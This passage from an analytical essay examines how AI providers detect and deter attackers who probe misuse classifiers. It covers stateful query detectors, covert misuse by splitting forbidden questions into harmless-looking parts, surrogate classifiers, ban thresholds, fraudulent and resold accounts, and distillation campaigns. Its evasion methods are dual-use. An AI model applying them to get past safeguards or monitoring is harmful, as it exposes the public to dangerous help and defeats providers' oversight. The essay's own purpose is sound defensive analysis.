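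| Whether a successful test is itself the harm | No, because the attacker still has to infect someone | Sometimes, because the answer may be what he wanted |

Antivirus software and AI misuse classifiers both need a threshold that ordinary customers will tolerate, and both give an attacker at least a yes or no to learn from. They differ mostly in who controls the test.

### What the provider gains from seeing every query

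Scan4You's customers paid to test their malware without antivirus companies seeing the failed attempts. Nobody can offer the same service for a hosted misuse classifier, because a reseller would have to pass the requests on to the provider. A provider that sees an attacker's first thousand refused attempts can block the technique before the attacker perfects it. The attacker also cannot keep an old version of the classifier on a disconnected computer.

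The provider can also check for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those with the highest priority, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. That error rate would be far too high for blocking people, but the flags can help staff decide which conversations to review. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not account for misuse that both missed. Anthropic says that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

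All of this depends on keeping records, which some honest customers dislike. VKTR, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their traffic with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several requests. Axios reports that in September the company introduced an option that it says protects privacy as well as keeping no data would, while still letting it police malicious use. Legitimate software companies wanted private malware scans for similar reasons. Seeing every query also helps only if the provider connects the suspicious ones and acts on them, for example by banning accounts.

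The attacker also needs a useful answer, so he can't reword a question as freely as a malware author can change the outside of a program that only has to keep running. If he changes the question too much, he gets an answer to a different one. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because the rewording had changed what the prompts asked. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

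### When one success is enough

An antivirus product may still catch a program when it runs, but a misuse classifier must block harmful output before the model finishes writing it. If a complete set of harmful instructions gets through, the provider can ban the user and fix the classifier, but it cannot take the instructions back. In this respect the AI attacker is more like a spammer who tests filters by sending real messages than a customer of a CAV service.

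How much one success helps an attacker depends on what he wants. One answer may be enough for someone who needs a single fact. Someone who uses the model to carry out a long intrusion needs it to keep working, so a block an hour later still disrupts him. A complicated weapons project has many steps, and Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that classifiers would greatly reduce the help an amateur gets with one. An amateur with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, independent of the others, would get detailed answers to all of ten steps only 0.6% of the time. But a universal jailbreak would make the steps far from independent, because a method that works on one question is likely to work on the next. Counting universal jailbreaks is therefore more informative than counting individual harmful answers.

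Some developers publish misuse classifiers that anyone can run, as Meta has done with Llama Guard. An attacker can practise on one of these as a surrogate, and the provider of the target system does not see the queries. The experiments on malware suggest that this would help against some targets and hardly at all against others. There is reason to expect it to help less against Anthropic's latest design, which uses a probe that reads activations from inside the protected model. Outsiders do not have these activations, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an ordinary classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than two ordinary classifiers did. A prompt that fools a published classifier might therefore still trigger the probe, though the study did not test surrogates directly.

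An attacker may not need to evade a classifier if he can get the same help from an openly released model. He can run that model on his own computer, where no provider sees his requests, and leave out any classifier that came with it. In the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work with other models, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of the exploit. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its Kimi models for others to run. The new classifier stopped Fable 5 from doing something that an attacker could already do with other models, but also caused more false alarms for programmers.

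The classifiers matter more for abilities that only the guarded models have, and those models may not keep their lead for long. SC Media reports that at Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models of the same class with fewer protections within six to twelve months. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks already allows for this by measuring each jailbreak against the tools available at the time. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. Anthropic rates this as a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when it assumes no other tool could find the flaw, and as a zero today, when every scanner detects it.

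## Detecting the probing itself, 2019 to 2026

One query from an attacker can look like anyone else's, but the thousands needed for a guided search usually have something in common. Trend Micro relied on this when it began to suspect every web address that Scan4You looked up. Since 2019, researchers have designed "stateful" detectors, which store earlier queries and analyze many of them together, by account or by similarity. This batch-level monitoring works only if the defender receives the queries, so it can protect a hosted detector but not an antivirus product on a disconnected computer.

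### A record for each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presented the first design of this kind, for image classifiers. An attacker changes a picture very slightly, submits it, and uses the answer to choose the next change. He stops when the classifier mistakes, say, a dog for a truck, although a person would still see a dog. Most of his queries are near-copies of one another, and ordinary users rarely send those.

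The service keeps a record of each user's recent queries for a limited time. To save space and reduce the risk to privacy, it stores 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture. A neural network computes these numbers, and the researchers trained it to give a rotated or brightened copy almost the same numbers as the original. When a new picture arrives, the service finds the 50 most similar ones from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the service reports an attack, closes the account and clears the record. The researchers set the threshold so that ordinary pictures in random order would cause an alarm 0.1% of the time.

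Two well-known attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. Each alarm closes an account, so the attacker has to open that many accounts. The attacks used about 14,700 and 325,000 queries respectively, so both triggered an average of one alarm every 51 queries. The detector could hardly have responded sooner, because it needs 50 earlier pictures for its comparison.

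An attacker who doesn't want to lose accounts can wait for his old queries to expire. If the service keeps them for 100 hours and he waits that long before each alarm, an attack with 288 alarms takes more than three years. Chen and colleagues estimated that storing 100 hours of queries would cost at most $0.14 a month per user, even if each user sent the 1,800 queries a minute that Google's image service then allowed.

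The design can't detect an attacker who practises on a surrogate, because he sends the real service only the finished picture. It also assumes that he wants to disguise one particular picture. If any mislabelled picture would do, he could submit unrelated ones, and with a classifier that was right 92% of the time he would find a mistake in about 13 tries. A malware author falls between these two cases, because he needs his own program to work but doesn't care what the file looks like. Successive versions of his file may therefore have much less in common than successive pictures.

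### Fingerprints from every account

Chen and colleagues kept a separate record for each user, so a new account started with an empty one. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared each query with recent queries from all accounts instead. Doing this directly would have been far too slow, because comparing one picture with a million others took 23 minutes on their server. Blacklight therefore reduces each picture to a small fingerprint:

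- it rounds the brightness values, which removes very small changes;
- it computes a hash for every short, overlapping stretch of the picture, mixing in a secret random value so that outsiders can't predict the result;
- it keeps 50 of these hashes as the fingerprint;
- it flags the picture if more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint.

A small edit changes only the hashes of the stretches that contain it, so most of this fingerprint stays the same, whereas the hash of a whole file would change.

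The researchers tested five attacks on four image datasets. Blacklight detected four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and the fifth after 19 to 48. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. It refuses every query it flags but doesn't ban anyone, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

In the same study, between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded against the 2019 design because the attacker continued from another account. The design flagged less than 2% of the attacker's queries. This comparison is a little unfair because the 2019 detector clears its record after each alarm and then needs 50 more pictures, so it can't flag more than about one query in 51. That may be enough if the attacker really loses an account with every alarm, but Blacklight has the advantage when accounts are cheap.

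The researchers suggest emptying Blacklight's memory about once a day, which saves storage and lets the service change the secret value. An attacker could get around refusals by stopping at each one and resuming after the next reset, but the fastest of the five attacks would have taken about three years this way.

A more practical problem is that harmless pictures can also resemble each other. A security camera, for example, may send almost the same view all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check to address this. After the detector finds a series of similar pictures, it examines how the classifier's scores change from one to the next. An attacker chooses each picture in response to the last result, so the scores tend to follow a trend, while the scores for a camera's pictures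 mostly vary at random. The service can run this check even if it never shows users the scores. Lau used a similar clue in 2008 when he searched VirusTotal for related files with a falling number of detections.

In one test, Blacklight flagged every harmless series of nearly identical pictures, and the new detector flagged none. Lee and colleagues also mixed attacks into harmless traffic. With its normal settings, Blacklight detected 91% of attack queries on the larger pictures, with a false-positive rate of 0.42. Settings that removed the false alarms reduced its detection rate to 54%. The new detector found nearly all of the attack queries with a false-positive rate of 0.06. The paper defines the false-positive rate in two ways, as a share of the harmless pictures and as a share of the alarms, so the difference between the detectors is more informative than either figure. The new detector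 needs a series of at least 15 similar queries before it makes the second check.

Stateful detectors, which look for similar queries, cannot avoid some trade-off between catching attacks and sparing harmless users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of these detectors. Attackers who know about a stateful detector can also adapt to it, and researchers have found ways around several of the earlier designs, so tests that use unmodified attacks probably overstate how well the detectors work.

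All of these experiments used images. Rashid and Such designed MalProtect to apply the same idea to malware detectors. Requests to an AI system pose a different difficulty, because two requests can serve the same purpose without sharing a word.

### Harmless requests that add up to misuse

In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He hadn't asked it how to build a bomb. At least the fireworks question would look harmless to a classifier that reads one request at a time.

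The researchers wanted to measure how much help someone could get by splitting up a forbidden task, and whether a detector would notice. Existing tests didn't suit this purpose, since models either answered the questions without objection or could solve them without help from a stronger model. The team therefore had an AI model rewrite questions from a test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. It started with 4,800 candidates in biology and kept those that met three conditions:

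- several strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer, which left 4,042;
- a safety-trained model refused to answer, which left 1,227;
- weaker models got the question wrong in at least four of five attempts, which left 50.

An attacker in this test has a weak model without safeguards on his own computer and access to a strong model that refuses dangerous requests. The weak model breaks a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, the strong model answers those it does not refuse, and the weak model combines the results. GPT-5 refused almost all of the questions when asked directly, so it answered 1.3% correctly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, splitting raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 46%.

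The test had only 50 questions. They were multiple choice, so a correct answer is far less than a finished weapon. But the jump for GPT-5 is too large to be an accident, and the jumps were largest for the models that refused most reliably. Better refusals can stop a direct request while doing little to stop the same request when it is split into parts.

The parts of split questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Meta's Llama Guard had an area under the ROC curve of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts, where guessing would give 0.5. Training it on examples of these same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

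The team then judged users instead of individual requests. For each user, the detector keeps the 30 most suspicious of up to 400 requests, and a language model reads them together to decide whether they point to misuse. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one. The larger model probably gained more because reading a history requires some understanding of how the requests relate to each other.

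A score of 0.86 means the detector would still rank 14 in 100 pairs of users the wrong way round. But the test was hard, because its honest users also asked questions based on the hazardous-knowledge test, which made them more like scientists in a sensitive field than typical customers.

Brown and colleagues kept the most suspicious requests because a record of only the latest ones would soon fill up with harmless material. Even so, false alarms rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history. The method also works only if all of a person's requests come from one account or from accounts the provider can link.

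### What a ban costs the attacker

A stateful detector doesn't have to recognise a successful attack if it can make the search for one expensive. Bans are the simplest way to do this. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated attack raises 100,000 flags before it finds a working jailbreak, and that the provider bans an account after its tenth flag in a month. The attacker then needs

100,000 / 10 = 10,000 accounts

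and if each fake account costs him $5, he pays $50,000 for them. The flagged requests themselves would cost at most about $3,000 if each were a short exchange at Fable 5.1's prices. Without bans, he could have sent them all from one account. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers that took about 660,000 queries ran on accounts exempt from bans, so it shows that such a search is possible but not what it would cost a criminal.

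A cost of $50,000 would deter most amateurs, but a ransomware group that expects to steal millions might consider it a reasonable investment, especially if it gets a universal jailbreak it can reuse or sell.

The rule also has to spare honest users. Suppose one averages a single false flag a month. If the flags are independent, the chance of reaching ten is

P = 1 − e⁻¹ (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/9!) ≈ 0.00000011

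or about 1 in 9 million. A service with 10 million such users would wrongly ban roughly one of them a month.

Real flags are not independent, because they depend on what a person works on. A biologist who studies a dangerous virus may ask borderline questions every day, and if the classifier flags one, it will probably flag the next. The table uses an assumed average of 15 false flags a month for her.

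| Flags before a ban | Accounts the attacker needs | Cost at $5 each | Chance that the biologist is banned in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | $50,000 | 93% |
| 20 | 5,000 | $25,000 | 12% |
| 30 | 3,334 | $16,670 | 0.04% |

The provider could easily overlook her if it checked only the average. Among a million users, 1,000 biologists like her would add just 15,000 flags a month, and the overall average could still be one per person. With a limit of ten flags, the independence formula predicts about one wrongful ban every nine months, but the provider would actually ban about 930 biologists in the first month.

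A limit of thirty flags would protect nearly all of them but cut the attacker's costs by two-thirds. A better solution is to treat accounts differently, for instance by giving a higher limit to a biologist whose employer has confirmed her work, or by having a person read the flagged requests before closing an account. Both take staff time, and the first gives criminals a reason to steal or imitate a confirmed account.

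Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, chose to refuse queries instead of banning accounts partly because an honest user who triggers a false alarm then loses one answer but keeps the account. But refusals alone wouldn't stop the hypothetical attack, because the classifier already refuses 100,000 requests in that example.

### Many accounts and resold access

An attacker could realistically run ten thousand accounts, since Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of more than 20,000. The company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Training one model on another's answers is known as distillation. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders from distilling Claude to build competing models.

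Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not stand out for a business customer. Moonshot's campaign used only hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, an average of several thousand per account.

The developers got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. In terms of the invented example, the reseller had already paid for the accounts and could spread the cost over many customers.

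Anthropic detected the campaigns mainly by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in the same pattern at coordinated times. A single request for expert data analysis is harmless, but hundreds of accounts were sending tens of thousands of variations on it. This method is closer to Blacklight's than to keeping a separate record for each user, and it worked because distillation requires a huge number of answers on a few subjects. Someone who wants help with one weapon or one intrusion sends far fewer requests, so the provider has less to compare.

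The figures cover only the accounts that Anthropic found, and the company made the attributions itself. They are still strong evidence that a determined organisation can spread its activity across enough accounts to defeat simple bans. The three developers had commercial reasons to spend heavily, so the figures don't show what a lone criminal would manage.

Resold access can also put many people behind one account. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic accused Chinese AI developers in September 2026 of secretly sending their own customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presenting the answers as their own models' work. In the history of such an account, one person's harmful requests are mixed with everyone else's harmless ones, and Brown and colleagues' detector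 did worst under this condition. Banning the account also cuts off the other customers, and the person the provider was looking for may move to the reseller's next account without noticing.

Unlike a CAV service, a reseller of AI access can't hide the queries themselves, but it can hide who sent them.

### Identity checks

Every rule that counts flags by account works better when accounts are harder to open. If a fake account cost $100 instead of $5, the accounts needed for the hypothetical attack would cost $1 million. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited most often. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually rely on the identity checks that banks already make, and point out that frequent switching between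 accounts may itself look suspicious.

Strict checks would exclude some honest people, such as those without the right documents or with good reasons not to give their names. They would also do little against a reseller that has a few genuine customers with clean records. But they could help the biologist, because a provider that knows who she is can be more patient when she is flagged. Anthropic has a similar plan for penetration testers who want to use Fable 5.

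By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting early evidence suggesting that new methods had reduced the data collected by distillation campaigns by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). If that held for campaigns of the size Anthropic described in February, between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges would still get through. That would leave a developer that needs millions of examples much worse off, but it might still be plenty for a criminal looking for one jailbreak.

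### Privacy, and misuse that has already happened

A provider can review a user's past requests only if it stores them. Some business customers pay for a promise that the provider will store none of their traffic, and if an attacker gets the same promise, the provider must judge each request without seeing the earlier ones. This helps explain why Anthropic began in 2026 to require 30 days of storage for its strongest models, and why it later offered an option meant to protect privacy while still detecting misuse.

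The image detectors worked without a full record of each picture. One stored 256 numbers per picture and the other stored hashes. An AI provider could likewise keep only the flag for a suspicious conversation and delete the text, but then its staff couldn't check whether the flag was right before banning the user. That would be particularly bad for the biologist. If the provider also deletes flags after 30 days and bans accounts at ten flags, a patient attacker can raise nine a month from each account indefinitely. With 1,000 accounts, the hypothetical attack would take about 11 months.

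Judging many requests together also takes time, and some will have received answers by then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. These are the most notable cases it found, so readers can't use them to estimate what share of misuse it detects or how long other cases lasted. Only one, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

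A provider may also notice that its traffic has changed before it knows who is responsible. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a sample from normal use. It raised the alarm correctly in 86.8% of tests, after about 40 inputs on average with the 100-score window. Ordinary checks may take days or weeks to reveal that a classifier has started failing.

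The test was easier than real use because the new inputs were mostly harmful and the normal ones harmless. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent with more varied traffic, unless the monitor had a representative sample for comparison. Its 100-score window is also tiny for a large service. At 10 million exchanges a day, the window would fill in less than a second, and one attacker's requests would hardly affect the scores. The method seems better suited to a single account or a group of connected accounts, although Leong didn't test it that way.

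Automation may make late detection less common. An automated search for a jailbreak has to send so many requests that it is probably as noisy as the AI agents the NCSC described in November 2026, though someone who already has the jailbreak can use it quietly.

### Retraining and bounties

Bans delay an attacker, which gives the provider time to change the classifier. The best-documented example is Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, which took about 18 days. If the provider fixes the weakness before the attacker can use it, his accounts and queries are wasted. An attack that needs 10,000 accounts is also much less worthwhile if its result works for only two or three weeks.

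Attackers can move quickly as well. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Switching to a new model is easier than finding a new jailbreak, but the speed suggests that a well-organised group won't be idle for long. Fast retraining can also hurt honest customers, as it did in June, because it leaves the provider less time to find and correct false alarms.

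A provider can retrain against a technique only after it has an example. It finds some examples through its own monitoring, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report a weakness, can supply others before anyone misuses them. The top reward in Anthropic's early tests was $15,000, which would not repay an attacker who had spent $50,000 on accounts, but bounty participants work with permission and don't have to replace banned accounts. Bounties are therefore most likely to attract people who would rather report a jailbreak than use it, so providers still need to monitor for people who would rather use one.

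### How much to tell a user after a refusal

Every refusal helps an attacker choose his next query, so a provider might prefer to reveal less. Chen and colleagues considered delaying bans for this reason. If a service closes an account immediately, the attacker learns which query triggered the ban. If it waits until the account's query count reaches 64, 128, 256 and so on, he learns only that something in the last batch was suspicious. But he may get twice as many queries out of each account and so need only half as many accounts. Smaller steps, each 10% above the last, limit the extra queries to 10% but reveal the moment of detection more precisely.

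Those extra queries returned only image labels to Chen and colleagues' attacker, but on an AI service they might return harmful answers. A provider that delays a ban therefore still has to refuse dangerous requests in the meantime.

Defenders could also give a suspected attacker false answers. Li and colleagues considered this for Blacklight but decided against it, because it would need more computing and record-keeping and might accidentally give the attacker a correct result. An AI provider has a stronger reason to avoid it, because after a false alarm an honest chemist could unknowingly receive wrong instructions for handling a dangerous substance.

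A provider can more safely keep a second classifier whose verdict it never shows. Leong tested this with 49 harmful inputs that an automated search had altered until one classifier accepted them. A second classifier, which the search hadn't used, still flagged 37 of them. The provider could use such disagreements to decide which accounts to investigate without alerting the attacker. If it also refused the requests, the attacker would learn something about the second classifier from each refusal.

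Honest users need to know at least that a classifier has blocked their request. Otherwise a programmer may spend hours looking for a fault in their software, and a scientist can't tell whether to reword a question, ask for access or use another tool. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers against distillation have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that customers may have to pay for a legitimate request even if the system blocks it and returns nothing. At a rate of 0.1%, a company sending 100,000 legitimate requests a day would lose 100 of them, and would reasonably want to know which ones and why.

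Vague refusals can also make attackers harder to distinguish from honest users. An honest user who doesn't know what went wrong will probably rephrase the question and try again several times. To a stateful detector, these retries look like the start of an attack, and with a limit of ten flags they could get the user banned.

The provider loses little by saying that it has refused a request and naming the general subject, such as biology or hacking, because the attacker already knows what he asked about and can see that he didn't get an answer. It makes more sense to withhold the classifier's score and the exact words that triggered it, since these would help him choose his next attempt, and most honest users can manage without them. A biologist who needs more detail could get it from staff after confirming who she is.
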